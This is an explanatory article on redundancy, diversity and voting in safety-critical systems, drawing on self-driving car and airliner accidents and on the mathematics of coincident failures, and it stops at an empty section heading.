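# Redundancy and diversity in safety-critical AI systems

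## What do redundancy and diversity protect against?

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one part fails. Diversity means making the redundant parts different in design, data or physical principle, so that they fail in different circumstances. Aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals have relied on both for decades, and engineers now apply them to machines that use trained neural networks to make decisions.

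The simplest system for detecting a pedestrian and braking a car has one camera, which sends images to one computer. The computer runs one neural network that marks the people in each image, and the result goes to the brakes. If mud covers the lens, the power supply dies or the network misses a person, the car keeps driving. The camera, computer and network are each a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. With a second camera, the computer and the network would still be single points of failure.

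A car can have many sensors and still have a single point of failure. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test SUV run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists one lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras on the SUV. The system reported no sensor failures on that trip. But all three kinds of sensor fed a single software stage that combined the readings, labelled each object and predicted its path. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier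 movement, so its predicted paths were wrong until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which used a radar and a camera. A complete path from input to output that can do the job alone is called a channel, so the SUV had two. Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and partly because the brake module could not rank two braking commands. In other words, the car had no voter, the component that compares the channels' outputs and chooses what the system does. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its braking avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the SUV hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, so 17 is probably too high. The only backup left that night was the human operator,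 who was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

### Random and systematic faults

Nothing on that SUV had broken. The software worked as Uber's engineers had designed it, but the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The rest of Uber's test fleet ran the same software, and a second computer running it in the same car would very likely have assigned the same wrong labels.

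IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can only be removed by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Morgan (2018) objected that the definition of random failure seemed incomplete, giving the example of stray photons hitting a bit in memory, which happens at random but doesn't involve any wear to the hardware.

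Corrupted bits matter for neural networks because everything a network has learned is stored in its parameters, a long list of numbers. *ESupNNet* (2026) is about detecting these "soft errors". One remedy is to inject errors during training so that the network learns to tolerate them, but this requires retraining the whole network and can reduce its accuracy when no errors are present.

An identical copy protects well against random faults. Two chips rarely suffer the same damage at the same time, so one can take over from the other, or comparing their outputs can reveal the damage. Tesla's 2019 driving computer took this approach. Slides by Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues show two identical chips, redundant power supplies, and cameras with overlapping views on redundant paths.

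An identical copy of a component provides almost no protection against systematic faults. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so it always produces the same response to an identical input, right or wrong. If two identical networks receive the same image and one misses a pedestrian, the other will too, and comparing their outputs will show no disagreement.

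Some design advice doesn't distinguish hardware faults from flaws that identical copies share. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, from a catalogue of design patterns by Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, recommends handling "highly uncertain" AI by running identical components and accepting a result only when they agree. This can catch errors caused by a damaged chip, but it can catch errors caused by a gap in the training data only if the copies receive inputs different enough to change the answer.

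The best-known case of a useless copy is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996. The rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds into the flight, both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an error in converting a number from one format to another. The software, largely inherited from Ariane 4, had no protection against this error, so the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

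Shutting down a unit with a broken chip is sensible when a working backup can take over. On Ariane 501, the hardware in both units worked, but they ran the same code on the same flight and failed from the same cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The inquiry board blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures".

Diversity protects against systematic faults. If the second copy is replaced with a network trained on different images, or with a lidar that measures distance directly, the channels no longer share every mistake. They still protect against random faults, since one channel keeps running if the other loses its chip. But they may still share many mistakes. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov for builders of autonomous vehicles, warns against assuming that diverse channels fail independently, because separate developers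 tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of two channels misses a pedestrian with probability p, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Then both miss with probability p². If p is one in a thousand, p² is one in a million. This calculation is valid only if the misses are independent.

A neural network does nothing at random, so Pai defines p as the combined probability of all the inputs that produce a wrong response. Two identical copies fail on the same inputs, so both are wrong with probability p, and the second copy gives no protection against the network's own errors. For two different networks, the probability that both are wrong usually lies between p² and p.

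Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is more sceptical of such numbers. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, and that methods that treat them like random failures of parts do not uncover the underlying design flaws. That seems right about finding flaws, but Pai's p can still describe how often they matter. However, an estimate of p is only as good as the sample of situations behind it. A test set without people crossing mid-block would have given too favourable an estimate of p for Uber's software.

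With three channels, a voter can follow the majority. Let R be the probability that one channel is right. All three are right with probability R³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability R²(1 − R). The majority is therefore right with probability R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³. For R = 0.99, this is about 0.9997, so failures fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

A majority vote among three independent channels, each right with probability R, improves on a single channel by R(1 − R)(2R − 1). The improvement is zero at R = ½ and negative below that. For example, three channels that are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 35 percent of the time. R is an average over conditions, so a detector that is right 99 percent of the time overall may still be wrong more often than not about a dark figure beside a bicycle at night. In those conditions,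 two wrong channels tend to outvote the one that is right.

The formula also leaves out the voter. If the voter works with probability 0.999, the system's reliability drops from 0.9997 to 0.9987, and the voter causes most failures. The voter is itself a single point of failure, which is a good reason to keep it simple.

### Stopping and carrying on

When two channels disagree, the disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which channel has it. An old rule for sailors was to take one chronometer to sea, or three, but never two. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental self-driving golf cart that had this problem because it measured the distance to obstacles with two sensors, a stereo camera and a lidar. No majority was possible, so the cart relied on the lidar and used the camera to check it. A third channel would have allowed the cart to outvote a single faulty one and keep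 driving.

Detecting a fault is enough if the machine can safely stop, as a factory press can. A rocket can't stop in flight, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the two units should have kept supplying their best estimates instead of stopping their output. A car can stop safely only in some places. The backup computer described in Waymo's *Building in layers of safety* (2016) had to pull over or stop the car if the main one went offline, but avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection. Engineers call a design that retreats to a safe state fail-safe, and one that keeps working after a fault fail-operational. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a fail-operational computer with two parts, which the company likens to independent engines. They normally share the work, and if one has a fault, the other takes over.

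### Missed hazards and false alarms

So far a failure has meant a missed pedestrian. A channel can also raise a false alarm when no pedestrian is there, and sudden braking on a busy road can cause a crash. The voting rule shifts the balance between these two errors. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when nobody is there, and that all errors are independent.

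| The car brakes when | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel detects danger | 1% | 1% |
| either of two channels does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| both of two channels do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three channels do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Acting on either channel cuts misses by a factor of a hundred but nearly doubles false alarms. Requiring both channels nearly doubles misses and cuts false alarms by a factor of a hundred. Requiring two out of three reduces both, but needs a third channel. In practice, false-alarm rates must be far lower than these, because a car that makes ten decisions a second with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would brake for nothing about six times a minute.

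Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so when the software found that only hard braking could prevent a crash, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. In the Tempe crash, the SUV covered about 19 metres in that second. A second channel can confirm a hazard without the delay, provided it is running. Waymo now lists independent collision-avoidance systems among its backups. These systems can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond.

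### When do two answers agree?

Classic redundant computers run the same program on the same input, compare the results bit by bit, and treat any difference as a fault. This test doesn't work for neural networks, because two correct outputs can differ. One network may draw its box around a pedestrian a few pixels wider than another, or report 91 percent confidence where the other reports 88. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* concludes that such outputs need to be compared by meaning, allowing for variation among correct answers. It proposes giving each copy of the network a slightly altered input, for instance with a little random noise, so that the calculations differ while the right answer stays the same. This may catch an error that depends on a few pixels, but it's hard to see how it would help with a kind of pedestrian that the network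 never learned to recognise.

Timing is another difficulty. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues suspect that even two similar networks may not finish at exactly the same time, so the voter has to synchronise them (*Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, 2021). If an answer is 50 milliseconds old, a vehicle travelling at 44 mph has moved about a metre since the network produced it.

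Numerical readings can count as agreeing if they are within a set tolerance of each other. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, use three sensors and a voter that compares readings this way for each measurement in a simulated autopilot. If exactly one pair of readings agrees, the voter outputs the midpoint of that pair and ignores the third. With a tolerance of 1 m/s, airspeeds of 230.0, 230.4 and 180 m/s would give 230.2 m/s. If all three agree, the voter outputs their average. If none agree, it also averages all three as a last resort, which lets a wildly wrong reading affect the result.

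With tolerances, unlike with bits, one reading can also agree with two others that disagree with each other, as 230.8 does with 230.0 and 231.6. The published formula has no branch for this case. A worse problem is two sensors drifting towards zero at the same rate, which is one of the fault patterns in the study. Once they have drifted far enough, they agree with each other and outvote the healthy sensor.

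A vote among networks can fail to produce an answer even when the outputs are simple labels, such as whether a traffic sign is a stop sign. The majority rule in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives no output unless more than half of the networks choose the same class, so the car needs a safe way to act when there is no majority.

An object detector can output any number of detections, each with a label and a box. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) counts two detections as the same object if their labels match and their boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.5. Two boxes of equal size just reach it when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Requiring labels to match can be dangerous. If three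 detectors all find the woman in Tempe but label her a person, a bicycle and a vehicle, no two of them agree, and a majority vote discards an obstacle that every detector found. For braking, it is more useful to vote on whether something is in the way.

Nagao and Machida tried three rules for combining detectors' results on images from a driving simulator: keep what any detector finds, what at least half find, or only what all find. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false detections. The first detector alone scored 0.522. Three different detectors scored 0.584 under the "any" rule, 0.560 under the "half" rule and 0.481 when all had to agree. But one of those three scored 0.588 by itself, so combining them was no better than choosing the best detector. Four detectors under the "half" rule scored higher, at 0.609. Running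 a single network on three cameras lowered the score under every rule, because the side cameras had a poorer view of the relevant objects.

No rule for combining detectors' outputs can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. In the average image, the first detector got about 19 percent of the objects wrong, counting false detections as objects. The share that every detector got wrong was about 7 percent with three detectors and about 4 percent with five.

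## How do airliners avoid depending on any single part?

An airliner's designer must assume that any part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. Under US law, no single failure on a large aircraft may cause a catastrophe. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a catastrophe as an outcome that kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

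The law also requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA translates into an average of about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is one way for things to go wrong, such as losing all control of the nose's up-and-down angle, so the figure does not apply to crashes as a whole. The figure comes from the Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted accidents caused by system design to be rarer than one in ten million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore partly a round guess, but the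 FAA has kept it because the resulting safety record has been acceptable.

Less severe outcomes may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million |
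| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Under the ban on single failures, a manufacturer can't argue that a part is so reliable that it needs no backup. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't accept a case based on probabilities.

A "single failure" also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If one leak could short-circuit three computers, the loss of all three counts as one failure. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes fire, loss of power, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance.

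A backup may also have stopped working without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden fault has disabled the backup. To meet the one-in-a-billion target, the main system may then fail no more than once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Aircraft computers therefore test themselves for hidden faults when the power comes on.

These calculations cover parts that wear out or break. For mistakes in design and software, the FAA relies mainly on a disciplined development process, because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

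### The Boeing 777

On older airliners, cables run from the pilots' controls to the hydraulic machinery that moves the surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals replace the cables, and computers calculate how far each surface should move. The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes the system from inside the company.

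When a pilot pulls the control column, sensors send its position to four mainly analog control units. These convert the position into numbers and pass them over three data lines to three digital flight computers. The computers calculate the commands and send them back to the control units, which drive the control surfaces.

Each of the three flight computers has three lanes, which are separate processors that all do the same calculations. One lane in each computer transmits the results. If a lane produces a wrong output, the other two lanes in that computer shut it down. Each computer also compares the commands from all three computers and sends on the middle one, so the control units receive the same command from every computer.

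The computers treat some sensor readings in the same way. The 777 has three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If the aircraft is at 200 feet and the altimeters read 198, 201 and 500, the average is about 300 feet, which is dangerously wrong, but the middle value is 201. When only one reading is faulty, the middle value always equals one of the good readings or lies between them. The method also works with two faulty readings if one is too high and the other too low. It fails if both are wrong in the same direction. For example, readings of 201, 480 and 500 give 480. Once one altimeter has failed, there is no middle value. If the remaining two differ by more than a set amount, the computers discard both, and the functions that use height have to operate without it.

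The lanes differ mostly in hardware. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the three lanes in each computer perform identical calculations but have different microprocessors and separate power supplies. Bartley calls all nine lanes "identical", which apparently describes their function but not their chips. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled in a newsgroup post, *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, that the lanes ran the same source code, translated for the three processors by three different compilers. This account rests on one outsider's memory, but if it's right, the design protects against a flaw in one chip or compiler, while a mistake in the source code would be present in all nine lanes.

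The defence against such a mistake lies outside the flight computers. In what Boeing calls direct mode, the four control units bypass the flight computers and move the surfaces according to the pilots' controls. Cables still operate two of the wing panels and a backup control for the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

### Airbus

Airbus builds each flight computer as a pair. One half, the control or command channel, calculates the commands and drives the control surfaces. The other half, the monitor channel, calculates what the commands should be. If the two differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer cuts off its own outputs and another computer takes over, so there is no need to work out which half is wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this design a diverse self-checking pair.

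Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that the threshold must be wide enough to allow for sensor inaccuracy and small timing differences, but narrow enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error below it.

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has five flight-control computers, and the pilots can fly safely with only one. Two are ELACs, which Thomson-CSF built around the 68010 microprocessor. The other three are SECs, which SFENA and Aerospatiale built around the 80186. The two types also have different functional specifications, with the more elaborate flight functions in the ELACs and simpler ones in the SECs. Each type has separate software for its control and monitor channels, so Airbus needed four software packages instead of one. If all five computers fail, the pilots still have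 mechanical links to the rudder and the stabilizer.

Airbus also keeps the hardware apart. The computers are in three places, and the wires to the control surfaces run under the floor, overhead and through the cargo compartment, so damage to one part of the aircraft shouldn't cut all the wires.

The channels still have much in common. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the two halves of a computer have hardware of basically the same design. A flaw in that design could therefore affect a control channel and its monitor together. The other type of computer protects against this. All the computers also depend on the same three units for air data, such as airspeed and the angle of the airflow.

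| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight computers | three, with three lanes each | two ELACs and three SECs, each with a control and a monitor channel |
| Processors | three kinds in each computer | one kind in the ELACs, another in the SECs |
| Software | the same calculations in every lane | four packages |
| Response to a wrong output | shut down the lane, take the middle command | shut down the computer, switch to another |
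| Last resort | mainly analog direct mode, some cables | mechanical links to rudder and stabilizer |

On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the electronics overheated and both ELACs stopped working. Traverse and colleagues traced the problem to a component in one batch of ELACs. They count this as one of two cases in service where the SECs' different design helped to keep the flight controls available.

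They also report that there are now fewer suppliers of electronic components, so two teams that choose parts independently are likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams decide together which parts will differ, which in this case produces more diversity than keeping the teams apart would.

Traverse and colleagues interpret the aviation rules as not clearly requiring a system to tolerate errors in its own design. Airbus chose to build in this tolerance in addition to following a strict development process. Bishop is cautious about how much diverse software can achieve, partly because experiments had found that programmers working separately often make similar mistakes. He also points out that diverse software doesn't protect a system from wrong requirements, since every version implements them.

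### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing's angle to the airflow, called the angle of attack, is already steep. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing added software called MCAS, which turned the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.

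On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but after he handed over to the first officer, the crew's corrections were no longer enough. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The right sensor was working throughout, but MCAS did not use it. In March 2019, another false reading from a left sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

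Such a design could pass the rule against single failures because the rule covers only catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. On Lion Air 610, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and several other alerts, which made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening.

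Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. There is no need to work out which sensor is right, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document pilots' response times. The FAA did this in its 2024 guidance, which also states that manufacturers should not use crew action as a substitute for good design.

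### Perpignan

Comparing two sensors would have solved the problem on Lion Air 610, but two faulty sensors gave similar readings on an A320 that crashed near Perpignan on November 27, 2008. The aircraft was on a check flight at the end of a lease. According to the 2010 report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, workers had rinsed it with water before painting it three days earlier and hadn't protected the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got inside two of the three sensors and froze as the aircraft climbed, so both stuck at almost the same angle.

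The A320's normal flight software requires information from at least two independent sources that agree. The two frozen sensors met this condition. If both read 4 degrees and the third correctly read 15, a majority vote would reject the 15, and taking the middle value would give 4. More elaborate voting rules wouldn't help much, because nothing in the three readings shows that the agreeing pair is wrong.

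The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, far too low for this kind of test, to check the automatic stall protection. The protection depends on the angle of attack, so it never activated. The stall warning did sound, because the third sensor was still working. By then, the automatic trim had turned the stabilizer fully nose-up. The flight computers switched to a mode in which pilots have to move the stabilizer by hand, but the crew didn't. When they applied full power, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea about a minute after the warning began, killing all seven people on board.

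The BEA called for better rules on check flights, and the European Union later adopted some. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 after it took off from Bilbao. This time the protection activated when it shouldn't have and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Europe's aviation regulator then told A320-family crews facing this problem to switch off two of the three air data units, which makes the computers drop the protection. It later ordered airlines to replace certain sensor models.

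### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a region of ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 had three, all of the same model. The crystals blocked them at nearly the same time, so the speed readings became inaccurate.

The flight computers normally reject one speed reading if it differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, the computers stop relying on either. They also react if the speed they are using drops implausibly fast. On this flight, the checks detected that the computers no longer had a reliable speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal protection against stalling.

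According to the BEA's final report, from 2012, the aircraft was flying level, and the crew could have kept it there by holding the nose and engine power steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the Atlantic, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

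The stall warning's behaviour also made the stall harder to recognise. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was at its slowest. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

Three identical probes protect well against a single blocked tube or broken heater, but poorly against weather that exceeds what that type of probe can handle. Within months, Europe's aviation regulator required A330s and A340s fitted with this manufacturer's probes to carry at least two from a different manufacturer. Regulators also revised their standards for ice crystals, and airlines gave pilots more training in flying without reliable speed readings and in recovering from stalls at high altitude. The training seems to me at least as important as the probes, because every backup on this flight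 eventually handed control to the crew.

### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 had an active and a standby measuring unit running the same software. The standby unit stopped a fraction of a second before the active one, so the main computer's attempt to switch to it failed.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to a routine that aligned the units before launch. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds into the flight on Ariane 4 so that a late hold in the countdown wouldn't mean restarting the alignment. One of its variables depended on horizontal speed, which built up about five times faster on Ariane 5. Both units stopped when this variable grew too large to convert to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. To save computing time, the programmers had protected only four of the seven variables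 that carried this risk. They left out the other three because those values could not get large enough on Ariane 4 to cause trouble.

The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

A second unit with software from another team might have survived if that team had protected the variable. But the specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so both teams would have lacked the information they needed. A test using that trajectory could have exposed the problem, since the software failed in the same way when investigators later ran it in a simulation of the actual flight. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and testing complete systems on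 realistic trajectories, with as much real equipment as possible.

### Specifications, slow change and incident reports

Airbus engineers write the functions of their flight computers in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition. Traverse and colleagues explain that software can check the specification's syntax, simulate it and turn much of it into code. Engineers can therefore work out what the output should be for a given input. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, so developers of a pedestrian detector use a large set of labelled examples instead. These examples don't specify what the network should do with an image unlike any of them. A written specification can still be wrong, as it was for MCAS and the Ariane software, which both did what their designers had specified.

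Aviation also changes slowly. Airbus's predecessors and partners tried out fly-by-wire with pilots on a Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985, before the A320 first flew in 1987 (Traverse, 2026, slides in *The Past Shapes the Future*). By contrast, a developer can retrain a neural network and send it to a whole fleet within days, and the old version's safety record is then only weak evidence about the new one.

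Slow rulemaking also has drawbacks. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that tightened the limits on hidden failures, grew out of working groups that began in the 1990s. A group the FAA set up in 2006 to reconcile their proposals finished in 2010, and the final rule followed 14 years later. Until then, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from approving an aircraft on which one hidden failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe.

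Public accident reports let every manufacturer learn from one company's crash, and Airbus engineers use incidents in airline service when they review specifications. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash gave developers of self-driving cars a similar chance to learn, but few failures of learned systems are investigated as thoroughly. Reports help only if someone acts on them in time. Before Air France 447, several crews had reported losing their speed readings in similar conditions. Air France had decided to replace the airspeed probes, but the first new ones arrived six days before the crash.

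Traverse's slides also cover three possible roles for AI in the cockpit: an adviser that helps with tasks such as radio messages, a virtual co-pilot that could land the aircraft if the pilot were incapacitated, and a "savior" that invents a solution in an emergency. Aviation grades how strict a development process must be from A, the strictest, to E. Traverse suggests C for the adviser and B for the other two, with a question mark after each grade.

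## How much does a second channel help if both fail on the same inputs?

The A320's flight-control computers run four separately written software packages. How much safety this adds depends on how often two or more packages would fail on the same input, which engineers call a coincident failure, whatever the cause. Separately written programs usually have more coincident failures than they would if they failed independently, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

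### Hard inputs

The explanation comes from a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* by Eckhardt and Lee (1985). It starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. If a very large number of teams each wrote a program from the same specification, the difficulty of input x, written θ(x), would be the share of those programs that fail on it. For example, θ(x) is 0.5 if half of the programs fail on x.

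Now take the programs of two teams at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x). The teams worked separately, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In service, the programs meet many different inputs. One program's failure rate, p, is the average of θ(x) over those inputs, and the rate at which both fail is the average of θ(x)². The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The difference is the variance, which measures how much θ(x) varies from input to input:

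P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the joint failure rate is higher than p², even though the calculation assumes that the teams have no influence on each other. Keeping the teams apart therefore doesn't make the failures independent.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs, or once in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million inputs. But if their failures are independent only within the hard inputs, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of those, or once in 10,000 inputs overall. The pair still fails a tenth as often as one program alone, but with independence across all inputs it would fail a thousandth as often.

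If two channels come from different kinds of development, each has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x) minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies this formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. If a single underlying difficulty makes both kinds of error more likely, the covariance can't be negative. Ghanem expects shared training data to increase it.

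### The coincident-failure ratio and phi

Ghanem divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict, and calls the result the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example above, it is 100. Another common measure is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no failure records:

phi = (P(both fail) − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

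Phi is 1 if the channels fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if they are independent. In the example it is only about 0.1, which looks like a weak correlation. The two measures differ so much because failures are rare. If phi stays at 0.1 while the channels get better, the ratio grows:

| Each channel fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with phi = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 53 | 1.9 |
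| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10 million | about 100,000 |

At low failure rates, the joint failure rate is roughly phi × p, where p is the failure rate of each channel and phi is the correlation between their failures. With a phi of 0.1, adding a second channel cuts the system's failure rate about tenfold, however reliable the individual channels are.

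With three channels, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine how often a majority vote will be wrong. Li (2026) constructs two cases in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* in which each of three components fails half the time and every pair fails together 27 percent of the time. In one case, mostly two components fail at once, and a majority vote would be wrong 73 percent of the time. In the other, usually only one component fails at a time, and a majority vote would be wrong 27 percent of the time.

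### The beta factor

Hardware engineers often use a simpler model. They assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable all the channels at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is one in a thousand and β is 5 percent, shared causes make both channels fail on 5 in 100,000 inputs, and independent failures do so on less than 1 in a million. Almost all joint failures therefore come from shared causes. For two channels with low failure rates, β nearly equals phi. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for choosing β, with items such as how far apart the channels are and whether their designs differ.

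The model understates the benefit of a third channel because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. In the example, a third channel would leave the 5 in 100,000 unchanged, although some real causes disable only two channels out of three. The model can also underestimate the risk of shared failure if an engineer chooses β for a new system from experience with an old one, because in software the amount of overlap can vary greatly from one set of programs to the next.

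### Channels that fail in different places

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If this happens often enough, the covariance between the two methods' failure probabilities is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent channels would. A beta factor can't represent this case because it can't fall below zero.

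Suppose a car drives half the time by day and half at night, and its camera misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 1.9 percent at night, for an average of 1 percent. Suppose a second channel also misses 1 percent on average. If the two channels' misses are independent, both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the second channel is another camera with the same day and night miss rates, both miss 1.81 in 10,000, even when their misses are independent within each period. If it is a sensor with the opposite pattern, missing 1.9 percent by day and 0.1 percent at night, both miss only 0.19 in 10,000 under the same assumption.

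*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this "forced diversity", and gives the example of a higher authority that requires each team to use a different programming language or testing technique. But the theory doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. Using two languages helps little if the difficulty lies in the geometry of the problem, since both programmers still have to get the geometry right.

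### Chains

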